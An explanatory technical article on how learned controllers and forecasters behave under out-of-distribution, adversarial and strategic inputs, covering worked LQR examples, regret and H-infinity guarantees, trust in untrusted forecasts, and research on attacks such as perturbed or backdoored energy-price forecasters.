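# How learned control systems behave when their inputs are chosen by adversaries or strategic agents

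## What counts as an out-of-distribution, adversarial or strategic input to a controller?

A controller is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Thermostats, autopilots and the software that steers a driverless car all contain one. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such rules, is older than the computer. Hazan and Singh (2022), in *Introduction to Online Control*, count James Watt's centrifugal governor among the earliest examples of control. It cut the steam to an eighteenth-century engine as the engine's shaft sped up. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rule by hand or computed it from a physical model. A learned controller instead gets its rule from data, either from recordings of a competent operator or from trial and error. Learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning, and researchers in that field call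 the rule a policy.

Engineers design or train a controller under some assumption about the inputs it will receive. An out-of-distribution input is one that was improbable or absent under the design or training conditions. An adversarial input comes from someone who chooses it to make the controller perform badly. A strategic input comes from someone who pursues their own goal and takes the controller's rule into account. People often confuse the three, partly because a single event, such as an unfamiliar car behaving oddly at a junction, can belong to any of them.

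### A car in its lane

Lane keeping shows all the parts. The state $x_t$ is the car's true situation at time $t$: its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading, its speed. The observation $y_t$ is what the controller receives of that state, here a camera image. The action $u_t$ is a turn of the steering wheel. The disturbance $w_t$ is any outside influence that changes the true state, such as a gust or a rut. A cost $c_t$ penalises distance from the centre and harsh steering. In Hazan and Singh's notation,

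$$x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = g_t(x_t),$$

and the controller has to pick actions that keep the sum of the costs low.

A controller operates in a closed loop, so its actions affect the inputs it receives later. For example, a steering command changes the images that the controller receives afterward. An image classifier has no such loop, since its label for one photograph does not affect the next photograph.

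Learned lane keeping has worked to some extent for a decade. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a neural network that learned to follow lanes and roads from less than a hundred hours of driving, using only the human's steering as the training signal. The network drove on highways and residential roads in sunny, cloudy and rainy weather. According to the paper, more work is needed to improve the network's robustness and find ways to verify it.

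### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning describes the same loop as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$ (cost with the sign reversed), and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is the policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

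$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

"Markov" means that the future depends only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. A car's offset from the centre is not enough to define a state, because a car drifting outwards and one returning can have the same offset. Adding heading and speed fixes this. When the policy receives only a partial view, such as an image, researchers add a set of observations and their probabilities and call the result a partially observable Markov decision process. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the more general framework.

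In this formalism, random outcomes are not chosen to help or hurt the controller. Hazan and Singh use the textbook example of a robot moving on a grid. It goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. There is a best route given those probabilities, but it may no longer be best if an opponent chooses the slips.

The designer seldom knows $P$, so a learning algorithm works from samples. It runs the current policy and records the states, actions and rewards. It then estimates which actions brought more reward than usual, shifts the policy towards them and runs it again, often millions of times. The expectation in $J(\pi)$ is an average over the trajectories that the policy generates. A state that those trajectories never reach contributes nothing to the average, so training does not correct the policy's behaviour there. The network will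 still return an action in that state, because a neural network returns an output for any input, but the action may be a poor one.

### How one bad action leads to worse ones

Suppose engineers train a lane keeper by imitation, fitting a network to reproduce the steering of recorded human drivers for each image. People stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings show little else. According to *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018), a network trained this way never learns to recover from a bad lateral position because it lacks the data. Even if nobody tampers with anything, the network may steer slightly too far to the right. The next image then shows the lane from an angle that few training images share, so the steering is less reliable and the car moves further out, where the camera's images are even rarer in the training data.

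Most statistical learning assumes that examples are independent draws from one distribution. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) points out that a learner violates this assumption when its outputs affect its future inputs. The paper's remedy, DAgger, has become standard. In DAgger, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in the states the policy visited, add those answers to the training data, and train again.

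The same gap appears in current driving systems. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of one driving network, one trained by imitation and the other by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing copies of itself. When both start near the edge of the road, the imitation-trained version steers too little and drifts off, while the self-play version slows down and works its way back. Positions near the edge are common in self-play but rare in logs of expert driving. This result is what the argument predicts, though it is a single illustrated case with no failure rate.

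How fast the errors grow depends on the kind of action. With discrete actions, such as chess moves, earlier theory limits the growth to a polynomial in the number of steps $H$. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the growth can be exponential with continuous actions, such as steering angles, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. For some such systems, every smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from recordings of the expert makes errors in operation that are exponentially larger in $H$ than its errors on the recordings. In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Each expert stabilizes its own system but not the other, and no single imitator can both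 copy the expert well and keep both systems stable. In the paper's simulation of such a system, random actions, or no action at all, did worse than the learned policies at first but better by the end.

Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the blow-up, but they ignore changes in the road until those actions are finished. Training on recordings that cover a wide enough range of possible states can also avoid it. If the recordings lack that coverage and the system is unstable by itself, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid the blow-up.

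### The smallest useful example

Strip the car down to one number. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the centre of the lane, $u_t$ the steering correction and $w_t$ the push of the wind, with

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost per step } x_t^2 + u_t^2.$$

This is a one-dimensional linear-quadratic regulator, the problem of controlling a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost. It is one of the few control problems with a simple exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive in one dimension.

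Leave out the wind at first. Suppose that the lowest possible total cost from position $x$ onwards is $Sx^2$ for some number $S$. That total must equal the cost of this step plus the lowest cost from the next position:

$$Sx^2 = \min_u \left\{ x^2 + u^2 + S(x+u)^2 \right\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -\frac{S}{1+S}\,x$. Substituting this back gives $S = 1 + \frac{S}{1+S}$, which simplifies to $S^2 = S + 1$. The positive root is $S = 1.618$, the golden ratio, and so

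$$u = -0.618\,x.$$

Each step removes about 62% of the offset. A car that starts 1 unit out is at 0.382 after one step and 0.146 after two.

Now add the wind. The cost from the next position becomes the expected value of $S(x+u+w)^2$, which expands to

$$S(x+u)^2 + 2S(x+u)\,\mathbb{E}[w] + S\,\mathbb{E}[w^2].$$

If the wind averages zero and is independent of the car's position and steering, the middle term vanishes. Steering can't change the last term, so the same rule minimises the average cost. Hazan and Singh point out that the noise need not follow a bell curve. If the wind has variance $\sigma^2$, the average cost settles at $1.618\,\sigma^2$ per step.

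The rule's loss depends heavily on the pattern of the wind, even when every gust has the same strength. If a fair coin decides whether each gust pushes the car by $+1$ or $-1$, the average loss is 1.618 per step. If every gust pushes by $+1$, the car settles 1.618 from the centre and steers by $-1$ at every step to stay there, so the loss is $1.618^2 + 1 = 3.618$ per step.

### Five assumptions about the inputs

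Theories of control differ mainly in what they assume about $w_t$, and each assumption brings its own measure of success.

| What the designer assumes about the inputs | Measure of success | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| They follow a fixed distribution | Average cost | Gusts with known statistics |
| The controller knows them in advance | Cost against the offline optimum | A mapped series of bends |
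| They are arbitrary within a bound | Regret | Weather that nobody has modelled |
| An adversary chooses them | Worst-case cost | Someone who wants the car in the ditch |
| An agent with its own goals chooses them | Outcome at equilibrium | A driver who wants to merge |

Classical optimal control minimises average cost, which here gives $u = -0.618x$. A controller that knew the whole sequence of pushes beforehand could instead compute the lowest-cost series of actions for that sequence, called the offline optimum. For the steady wind, the offline optimum is to steer by $-1$ from the first step and stay on the centre line, at a cost of 1 per step. Real controllers have forecasts at best, and comparing their cost with that of the offline optimum shows how much a wrong forecast adds.

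Often the designer knows only a bound, say $|w_t| \le 1$. Then no one can work out an optimal policy ahead of time, as *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) observes, because which policy is best depends on disturbances that have yet to happen. Regret takes hindsight as its standard. It is the controller's total cost minus that of the best policy in a comparison class $\Pi$, for the least favourable sequence of disturbances:

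$$\text{regret}_T = \max_{w} \Big[ \text{cost}_T(\text{controller}, w) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \text{cost}_T(\pi, w) \Big],$$

where $\text{cost}_T(\pi, w)$ is the total cost of following $\pi$ for $T$ steps under the sequence of disturbances $w$.

If $\Pi$ contains rules with a constant term, then in the steady wind $u = -0.618x$ does worse than the best rule in $\Pi$ by about 2.618 at every step. A controller with good regret adapts so that its average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. The choice of $\Pi$ matters because, as Hazan and Singh note, such a guarantee is in general impossible against the best of all conceivable policies.

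Robust control omits the subtraction and measures a rule by the largest cost that any permitted sequence can cause. For $u = -0.618x$, the steady wind is that sequence, and the long-run cost is 3.618 per step. The rule $u = -x$, which cancels the whole offset at once, has a long-run cost of at most 2 per step. But its cost is also 2 in the coin-toss wind, where the standard rule's is 1.618. Which rule is better therefore depends on the wind. Hazan and Singh make the same point with a drone. They argue that wind is not independent noise, so designing for the average is too optimistic, but a drone designed for every storm will fly slowly and waste fuel on a sunny day.

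Regret and worst-case cost are more alike than the table suggests. Both take a maximum over all the permitted sequences, and papers on regret often call their disturbances adversarial. The two measures differ because regret subtracts the cost of the best policy in a comparison class, so a storm that would have raised the cost of every policy in that class adds little to regret but a great deal to worst-case cost.

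Other people on the road don't fit any of this very well. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov game, in which the next state depends on both players' actions and each player has its own reward. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium policy is also a worst-case policy, and Hazan and Singh treat worst-case control as a two-player game of this type. Traffic is different because a driver who wants to merge does not want a collision, and a car that treats every such driver as an enemy may never leave the slip road. Gleave and colleagues add that in collaborative games like driving, even an optimal policy may be open to exploitation.

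### Where the inputs enter

Inputs reach the loop through the observations, through the state itself, or through other agents in the same environment.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, isolate the case of false observations. An adversary replaces the true state $s$ with some $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set, the policy acts on $\nu(s)$, and the environment moves on from $s$. Their illustration is a car with a wrong GPS position that plans a sensible route and hits a wall. In the one-dimensional example, an error $\delta$ in the measured offset turns the action into $-0.618(x+\delta)$, and the next true offset is

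$$0.382\,x - 0.618\,\delta + w.$$

The false reading can do harm only once the controller acts on it. The problem is meaningful only if $\delta$ is limited. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget and usually write it as $\varepsilon$. It is part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker can change, what they know and what they want.

A disturbance changes the true state, however good the sensors are. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their own problem from the robust Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities are the least favourable in a set. The robust process is a better model of a change in the vehicle's mass or dimensions. Tampering with the steering command on its way to the wheels also counts as a disturbance, because in the example a change to $u_t$ has the same effect on the next position as an equal change to $w_t$.

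Other agents usually cannot edit a camera feed. As Gleave and colleagues stress, pedestrians and drivers can change the image only in physically possible ways, so they cannot make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot alter anyone else's. Other agents can, however, change the observation and the state at the same time. For example, a car that cuts in changes the image and also takes up the space ahead.

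Wu and colleagues' survey of attacks on reinforcement learning lists five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Rewards shape a policy during training, and an attack on the policy changes the controller itself, so neither is an input to a finished controller.

### Telling the three kinds apart

The route an input takes to a controller is weak evidence of why it arrived. Rarity is also a poor guide to how dangerous an input is. In Gleave and colleagues' simulated wrestling and blocking games, opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, even though the trained robots had never faced anything like them. An opponent optimised against one particular robot won 86% of its blocking games.

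If the car had a different controller, snow would still cover the lane markings. Someone who had searched for a pattern of paint that sends the old controller across the line would have to search again, and would presumably do so for as long as they wanted a crash. A driver who cuts in because the car always brakes would stop if the new controller did not brake, or if drivers were fined for cutting in. That driver's behaviour may also be out-of-distribution, if nobody cut in like that on the human drivers in the training data.

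## What does a controller lose when it cannot know its future inputs?

A controller that knew every future disturbance could compute the offline optimum without knowing whether the disturbances came from wind, sabotage or an impatient neighbour. This assumes that the disturbances don't depend on what the controller does, which is true of wind but not of a driver who reacts to the car.

### The offline optimum

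In the car example, with $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$ and a cost of $x_t^2 + u_t^2$ per step, the lowest total cost from position $x$ without wind was $Sx^2$, where $S = 1.618$. Known future wind makes one side of the lane better than the other: if the wind is about to push the car to the right, the car does better slightly to the left. The lowest cost therefore becomes $Sx^2 + 2q_t x$ plus a constant, where $q_t$ sums up the wind from step $t$ onwards. The best action minimises

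$$x^2 + u^2 + S(x+u+w_t)^2 + 2q_{t+1}(x+u+w_t).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{S(x+w_t) + q_{t+1}}{1+S}.$$

Substituting this back and collecting the terms that are linear in $x$ gives a rule for $q_t$:

$$q_t = \frac{S w_t + q_{t+1}}{1+S} = 0.382\,(S w_t + q_{t+1}).$$

Each further step into the future multiplies the wind by another 0.382. Written out in full, the action is

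$$u_t = -0.618\,x_t - 0.618\,w_t - 0.236\,w_{t+1} - 0.090\,w_{t+2} - \dots$$

The first term is the ordinary feedback rule. The others prepare for future wind, and each step further ahead gets 0.382 times the weight of the step before. The same fraction of an offset remains after one step of feedback. The two are related because when a car recovers quickly from a push, preparing for it long in advance helps little.

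Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, derived the same structure for systems with many dimensions:

$$u_t = -Kx_t - (R+B^\top P B)^{-1}B^\top \sum_{\tau \ge t} (F^\top)^{\tau-t} P\,w_\tau.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ describe how the state and action determine the next state, $R$ is the penalty on acting, $P$ corresponds to $S$, $K$ is the feedback gain, and $F = A - BK$ corresponds to 0.382.

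In the example, the best action minimises an expression that is quadratic in $u$, with leading coefficient $1+S = 2.618$. If the controller steers by $d$ more or less than the formula prescribes, that step therefore adds $2.618\,d^2$ to the total cost. The comparisons of good and bad forecasts that follow depend on the size of $d$.

### Model predictive control

Real controllers plan from forecasts. In model predictive control, the controller measures the current state, takes forecasts of the next $k$ disturbances and computes the best $k$ actions. It carries out only the first action, then repeats the process at the next step. The planner also needs a penalty on the car's position at the end of the plan. If that penalty is $Sx^2$, the controller in the example uses the first $k$ weights in the formula and drops the rest.

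Predicting a few steps ahead works nearly as well as knowing the whole future. Suppose every gust pushes by $+1$. The weights add up to 1, so the offline optimum adds a constant correction of $-1$ to the feedback. A controller that ignores the future omits this correction, so $d = 1$ and the extra cost is again 2.618 per step. One exact prediction cuts this to 0.382, two to 0.056 and three to 0.008.

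Yu and colleagues proved that the value of each additional prediction falls exponentially, whether the disturbances are random or an adversary picks them from a bounded set. They measured performance by dynamic regret, the controller's cost minus that of the offline optimum. The number of predictions that model predictive control needs to keep dynamic regret below a constant over $T$ steps grows only logarithmically with $T$. In the steady wind, five predictions keep the total extra cost below 1 for a thousand steps, and eight do so for a million. These results assume exact predictions.

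*On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) bounds the regret of a controller with inexact predictions by two terms. The first shrinks exponentially as the forecast gets longer. The second grows with the forecast's errors, but an error counts exponentially less the further ahead it is. This suggests that a longer forecast can do little harm. However, at the highest noise level simulated in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), regret was lowest with a horizon of 20 steps, and it fluctuated and rose between 30 and 100 steps. The study covers systems whose dynamics change over time, and it leaves open how to choose the best horizon for a given level of error.

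### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose the wind stays at $+1$ and the forecast is either always right or always has the wrong sign. The controller can multiply the forecast by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before using it. The correction for wind should be $-1$, but it is $-\lambda$ if the forecast is right and $+\lambda$ if the sign is wrong. The extra cost per step is therefore $2.618(1-\lambda)^2$ or $2.618(1+\lambda)^2$, respectively.

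| Trust in the forecast | Extra cost, forecast right | Extra cost, wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\lambda = 0$) | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Half ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.65 | 5.89 |
| Full ($\lambda = 1$) | 0 | 10.47 |

If the controller fully trusts a wrong forecast, its loss is four times what it would be with no forecast, because it steers with the wind instead of against it and the car settles 3.24 from the centre. A controller that half trusts the forecast gets three quarters of the benefit when the forecast is good, and when the forecast is bad its loss is a little over half what it would be with full trust.

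Suppose the forecaster gets the wind's direction right on a share $p$ of days. Full trust beats no trust only if $p$ is above 75%. The best fixed level of trust is $\lambda = 2p - 1$, which is one half for a forecaster who is right three days in four. The average extra cost is then 1.96 per step, compared with 2.62 for either full trust or no trust. But choosing $\lambda$ this way requires knowing $p$, and $p$ has to stay constant.

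### Consistency and robustness

*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies what a controller can guarantee when the accuracy of its forecasts is unknown. It uses the competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of the controller's cost to that of the offline optimum. A controller is consistent if this ratio is close to 1 when the forecasts are exact, and robust if the ratio stays below some fixed number however bad the forecasts are.

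In the steady wind, the offline optimum has a cost of 1 per step, so a controller that fully trusts its forecast has a ratio of 1 when the forecast is perfect and 11.47 when it has the wrong sign. This controller is as consistent as possible, but it is not robust, because worse forecasts can raise its ratio without limit. With a forecast of $-10$, for example, the extra cost is 317 per step. A controller that ignores forecasts is robust but not consistent, because its ratio is 3.62 whatever the forecast.

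One simple way to get both properties is to follow the forecast until its accumulated error passes a threshold and ignore it from then on. Li and colleagues proved that this works, but explained that it is unsatisfactory because the proof requires a threshold close to zero. The controller therefore discards any forecast that is slightly off, including many that would have been useful. Both definitions cover only the extremes, and most forecasts fall between them.

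### λ-confident control

Their main proposal, λ-confident control, is the discounted forecast from the table. It applies the full feedback term and multiplies the forecast term by $\lambda$. For a fixed $\lambda$, they proved that

$$\text{competitive ratio} \le 1 + 2\|H\|\left(\frac{\lambda^2 E}{\text{OPT}} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{C}\right),$$

where OPT is the offline optimum's cost, $H$ and $C$ depend only on the system, and $E$ is the forecast error. The second term in the brackets is the price of distrusting a good forecast, and the first is the price of trusting a bad one. $E$ is not the usual mean squared error. It weights each mistake by its effect on the controller's actions, so two forecasts with equal mean squared errors can have quite different values of $E$.

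The best $\lambda$ depends on $E$, which nobody knows beforehand, so the self-tuning version learns $\lambda$ during operation. At each step it picks the value that would have worked best on the data so far. In one dimension this is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\sum_{s<t} \eta_s(w)\,\eta_s(\hat w)}{\sum_{s<t} \eta_s(\hat w)^2}, \qquad \eta_s(w) = S\sum_{\tau=s}^{t-1} 0.382^{\,\tau-s}\, w_\tau,$$

where $\hat w$ is the forecast and $w$ the wind that came. This is the slope of a least-squares line through the origin, with the correction that the forecasts called for on one axis and the correction that the wind called for on the other. If the forecasts have been exact, $\lambda$ is 1. If they have been twice too large, it is 0.5. If they have always had the wrong sign, the slope is $-1$, but the guarantee assumes that $\lambda$ stays between 0 and 1, so a controller within its terms would use 0.

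The guarantee for the self-tuning version is

$$\text{competitive ratio} \le 1 + 2\|H\|\frac{E}{\text{OPT} + C E} + O\!\left(\frac{(\mu(w)+\mu(\hat w))^2}{\text{OPT}}\right).$$

The middle term levels off as $E$ grows, so even very poor forecasts add only a bounded amount. The last term depends on the variation $\mu$, which compares the earlier parts of a sequence with its later parts. This term is small if the wind and the forecasts change smoothly and settle down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose when the variation is high.

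They tested the method in three simulations. In the first, a robot follows a cloud-shaped path for up to 240 steps and learns each target position only just before it has to adjust its velocity. $\lambda$ started at 0.3 and settled at a suitable value at each of three error scales, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. In the second, a station keeps its batteries near a set level while electric cars arrive and draw power. They ran it with ten chargers and invented arrivals, then with 52 chargers and a real charging network's records for 1 November 2018. In the robot and charging tests, the self-tuning controller's competitive ratio nearly matched that of the best fixed $\lambda$ at each level of error. The third was cart-pole, a standard problem in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Over 2,000 runs, the method stayed among the best at every noise level, although it planned with a linear approximation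 of a nonlinear system.

These tests support the claim that the method can find how much to trust a source of steady quality. They are much weaker evidence about adversaries, because every forecast error was drawn independently from one distribution, and the "worst case" in the robot and charging tests was the worst-performing of five random runs.

### When the future is known

Some inputs are known in advance, and the most important is the controller's own task. Yu and colleagues show that following a planned path is mathematically the same as resisting a disturbance. If the car has to track a line $d_t$ instead of the centre, its distance from that line obeys the earlier equation with the disturbance $w_t + d_t - d_{t+1}$. A mapped bend or a scheduled lane change is therefore a disturbance that the controller can know exactly, any number of steps ahead.

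The controller has to forecast other inputs, and a shorter horizon does not always make the forecast more accurate. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports forecast errors for a site that combines car charging with solar panels. Shorter horizons improved the forecasts of charging demand but made no difference to those of solar power or electricity prices. Prices do not always need a forecast, however. The German day-ahead market sets all of the next day's prices at once, so a factory has to guess them only if it plans before the auction.

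Other people's actions are the hardest inputs to predict. A forecaster trained on past traffic learns how drivers behaved around the cars of that time. Its forecasts may be excellent until the new controller goes on the road and drivers begin to respond to it. The forecast error then depends on what the controller does, so there is no fixed sequence of future inputs that a better forecaster could predict.

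### Forecasts that fail under ordinary conditions

Replanning handles some kinds of forecast error much better than others, even when the mean squared error is the same. In the one-dimensional example, if the errors are independent with mean zero and variance 1, they partly cancel in the weighted sum, and the extra cost is 1.17 per step. If the error is $+1$ at every step, nothing cancels and the extra cost is 2.62 per step.

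Recent studies of energy systems fit this pattern. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) added random noise of up to 30% to forecasts of sunshine and demand, and the controller's average regret rose by only 3.75%. The noise had zero mean, and the controller read the battery's true charge before each new plan. By contrast, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (2026) warns that replanning can repeat the same mistake if forecast errors persist. The paper's planner, which assigns jobs to a fleet of robots, gives predicted requests less weight in any context where recent predictions have been poor. A learned $\lambda$ is based on the same idea.

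*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) reports a much larger failure in its comparison of controllers for a house with an electric car. As the forecast got worse, the time the house spent outside the comfortable temperature range under model predictive control rose from 103 to 1,443 hours a year. The bill changed by at most 10 New Zealand dollars, so someone who watched only the cost would have missed the failure. The learned controllers were almost unaffected, partly because they had a guard that acted on the measured temperature. Without the guard, the proposed controller left the house outside the range for 877 hours even with a perfect forecast.

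### Forecasts that someone alters

Forecasters use data from outside the system they serve, which gives attackers a way to interfere. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) studies a grid operator's plans for reconnecting customers after a power cut. An attacker who alters public inputs such as weather data can distort the load forecast so much that the resulting plan is impossible to carry out.

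Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, measured the financial damage. They trained a neural network to forecast German electricity prices and used its forecasts to schedule simulated factories, which save money by using more power when it is cheap. The attacker knew the network's weights and could change its inputs by a limited amount. One attack was designed to make the forecast as inaccurate as possible. The other, the mirror attack, was designed to flip the day's prices around their average so that expensive hours looked cheap.

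The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack did, but it cost the factories less. It tended to move the whole day's prices up or down together, and a factory that must make a fixed amount of product each day gains nothing by reacting to such a shift, because the cheapest hours stay the same. The mirror attack changed how the hours ranked by price. For control, the direction of a forecast error can matter more than its size, as it does in the steady wind.

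The losses depended heavily on the attack's budget. One simulated plant, which uses 100 megawatts to make hydrogen from water, saved €896,000 in November 2024 by following the unaltered forecasts. The mirror attack reduced this saving by €40,900 with a budget of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and by €785,500 with half a standard deviation. The larger attack cost an aluminium plant €401,500, more than the €305,000 it had saved, so it would have done better to run at a constant rate. Kortmann and Cramer regard a tenth of a standard deviation as the most that a human user might overlook, and at that level all four plants they modelled kept more than 90% of their savings. This is fairly good news, but the threshold rests on how the altered data look when plotted, and the mirror attack is a simple heuristic that a determined attacker could probably improve on.

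*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines a less visible attack, in which someone tampers with the forecaster during training. The tampered model behaves almost normally until a particular pattern appears in its input data, then produces a forecast designed to disrupt the grid. On ordinary data from one test network, its mean squared error was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for an untampered model. When the pattern appeared, the cost of running a simulated local grid with storage and car charging averaged 27.8% above the optimum, compared with 3.1% with the untampered model. Two standard anomaly detectors were barely better than chance at detecting the altered data.

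### A source that is accurate until it matters

When a controller learns $\lambda$ from past errors, a source can earn its trust with accurate forecasts and then exploit that trust with wrong ones. Suppose that the wind stays at $+1$ throughout and the forecasts are exact for the first 100 steps. By then $\lambda$ is 1. If the forecasts now switch to $-1$, the first wrong step adds the full 10.47 to the controller's loss. After ten wrong steps $\lambda$ is still about 0.84, because the rule counts the whole history, and $\lambda$ takes about 100 wrong steps to fall to zero. Over the 200 steps, the controller's total loss is roughly what it would have been if it had ignored the forecasts from the start.

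An attacker can do better by being honest when little is at stake. If the wind is 0.1 for 100 steps, exact forecasts save only 2.6 in total. The source then forecasts a single gust of $-1$, but the actual gust is $+1$. The controller prepares for the wrong gust and loses 4.7, whereas one that ignored forecasts would have lost about 1.4. The extra loss of about 3.3 is more than the honest forecasts saved. The rule reacts fast here because it gives large forecasts more weight than small ones, but $\lambda$ drops to about 0.4 only after the gust has passed.

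The guarantee does not rule out either attack. A forecast that stays at $+1$ and changes sign only at the last of $T$ steps already has variation $\mu = 2(T-1)$. The last term of the bound then grows in proportion to $T$, which makes the bound too weak to be useful.

*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) removed the variation term and extended the approach to nonlinear systems with constraints. This is an improvement, but a patient attacker can still exploit two weaknesses. The method can score a forecast that looks $k$ steps ahead only after those $k$ steps have passed, so it keeps trusting a source for a while after the source's forecasts turn bad. The guarantee also applies to the total cost of a run, and a short, severe failure may barely change that total if the run is long.

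Chen and colleagues' tampered forecaster would presumably receive a high $\lambda$ while the triggering pattern was absent, but no statistic of its past errors can show what it will do when the pattern appears. A designer can limit the damage by capping $\lambda$ regardless of the forecaster's record. In the steady wind, a cap of 0.5 reduces the control cost of a wrong-signed forecast from 10.47 to 5.89 per step, but adds 0.65 per step whenever the forecast is right.

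## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the disturbances?

A controller can also be designed without forecasts, using a guarantee that holds for every permitted sequence of disturbances. There are two main kinds of guarantee in control theory. H-infinity control limits the controller's loss in proportion to the strength of the disturbances. Nonstochastic control limits the controller's regret, which is its extra loss compared with the best rule in a class of simple rules.

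### H-infinity control

The energy of a disturbance is the sum of $w_t^2$ over the whole run. H-infinity control looks for the controller with the lowest worst-case ratio of cost to energy:

$$\min_{\text{controller}} \; \max_{w} \; \frac{\sum_t (x_t^2 + u_t^2)}{\sum_t w_t^2}.$$

In the car example, a long, steady wind is the worst case for any rule $u = -kx$ with a gain $k$ between 0.618 and 1, and the ratio approaches $1 + 1/k^2$. Under the coin-toss wind, the average cost of such a rule is $(1+k^2)/(k(2-k))$.

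| Gain $k$ | Average cost, coin-toss wind | Worst ratio of cost to energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| 0.7 | 1.637 | 3.041 |
| 0.8 | 1.708 | 2.563 |
| 0.9 | 1.828 | 2.235 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Full worst-case design raises the average cost by 24%, but the first part of the protection adds little to it. Raising the gain from 0.618 to 0.8 lowers the worst ratio by 29% and raises the average cost by less than 6%. Going from 0.8 to 1 lowers the ratio by another 22% but raises the average cost by 17%. The first increase is small because the average cost is nearly flat around its minimum.

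Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, describe H-infinity control as a zero-sum game in which nature is the adversary. To solve the game for the car, suppose that the adversary wants to raise the car's cost but pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of energy. If $Px^2$ is the value of the game from position $x$, then

$$Px^2 = \min_u \max_w \left\{ x^2 + u^2 - \beta w^2 + P(x+u+w)^2 \right\}.$$

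Solving for $w$ and then for $u$ gives

$$P = \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac14 + \tfrac{\beta}{\beta-1}}, \qquad u = -(P-1)\,x.$$

When the penalty $\beta$ on the adversary's energy is very large, the adversary hardly pushes, $P$ is 1.618 and the car follows the standard rule. As $\beta$ falls, the gain rises. The solution requires $\beta$ to be larger than $P$, because otherwise pushing harder always adds more to the damage than to the penalty. At $\beta = 2$, $P$ is also 2 and the gain is 1. At any smaller $\beta$, the damage has no limit. So no controller can guarantee a ratio below 2, even with memory or a nonlinear rule.

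This guarantee assumes no distribution for the gusts and no limit on their size. With a gain of 1, the car's next position equals the last gust, so its cost is exactly twice the gusts' energy, whatever their pattern. An attacker therefore gains nothing by arranging the gusts cleverly. But the controller also fails to use patterns that it could have exploited, which is one reason *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues, 2019) calls worst-case methods "overly pessimistic".

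### Learning from past disturbances

Agarwal and colleagues instead add a learned correction to a fixed feedback rule. The simplest version for the car is $u_t = -0.618\,x_t + m\,w_{t-1}$, where $w_{t-1}$ is the last gust and $m$ is a weight whose value depends on the wind.

| Wind, every gust of strength 1 | Cost with gain 0.618 | Cost with gain 1 | Cost with the best $m$ | Best $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
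| Always to the right | 3.618 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Coin toss | 1.618 | 2 | 1.618 | 0 |
| Right and left in turn | 0.724 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.447 |

In the steady and alternating winds, the best weight does as well as the offline optimum. In the coin-toss wind, the last gust does not help predict the next, so it is best to make no correction. A designer who does not know which wind will come can let the controller learn $m$ while it runs.

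The full algorithm first recovers each disturbance from the dynamics. If the system follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$ and the controller knows $A$ and $B$, it can compute

$$w_{t-1} = x_t - Ax_{t-1} - Bu_{t-1}.$$

A car that was at 0.5, steered by −0.3 and ended up at 1.2 must have received a push of 1. The controller then acts on a weighted sum of the last $H$ disturbances:

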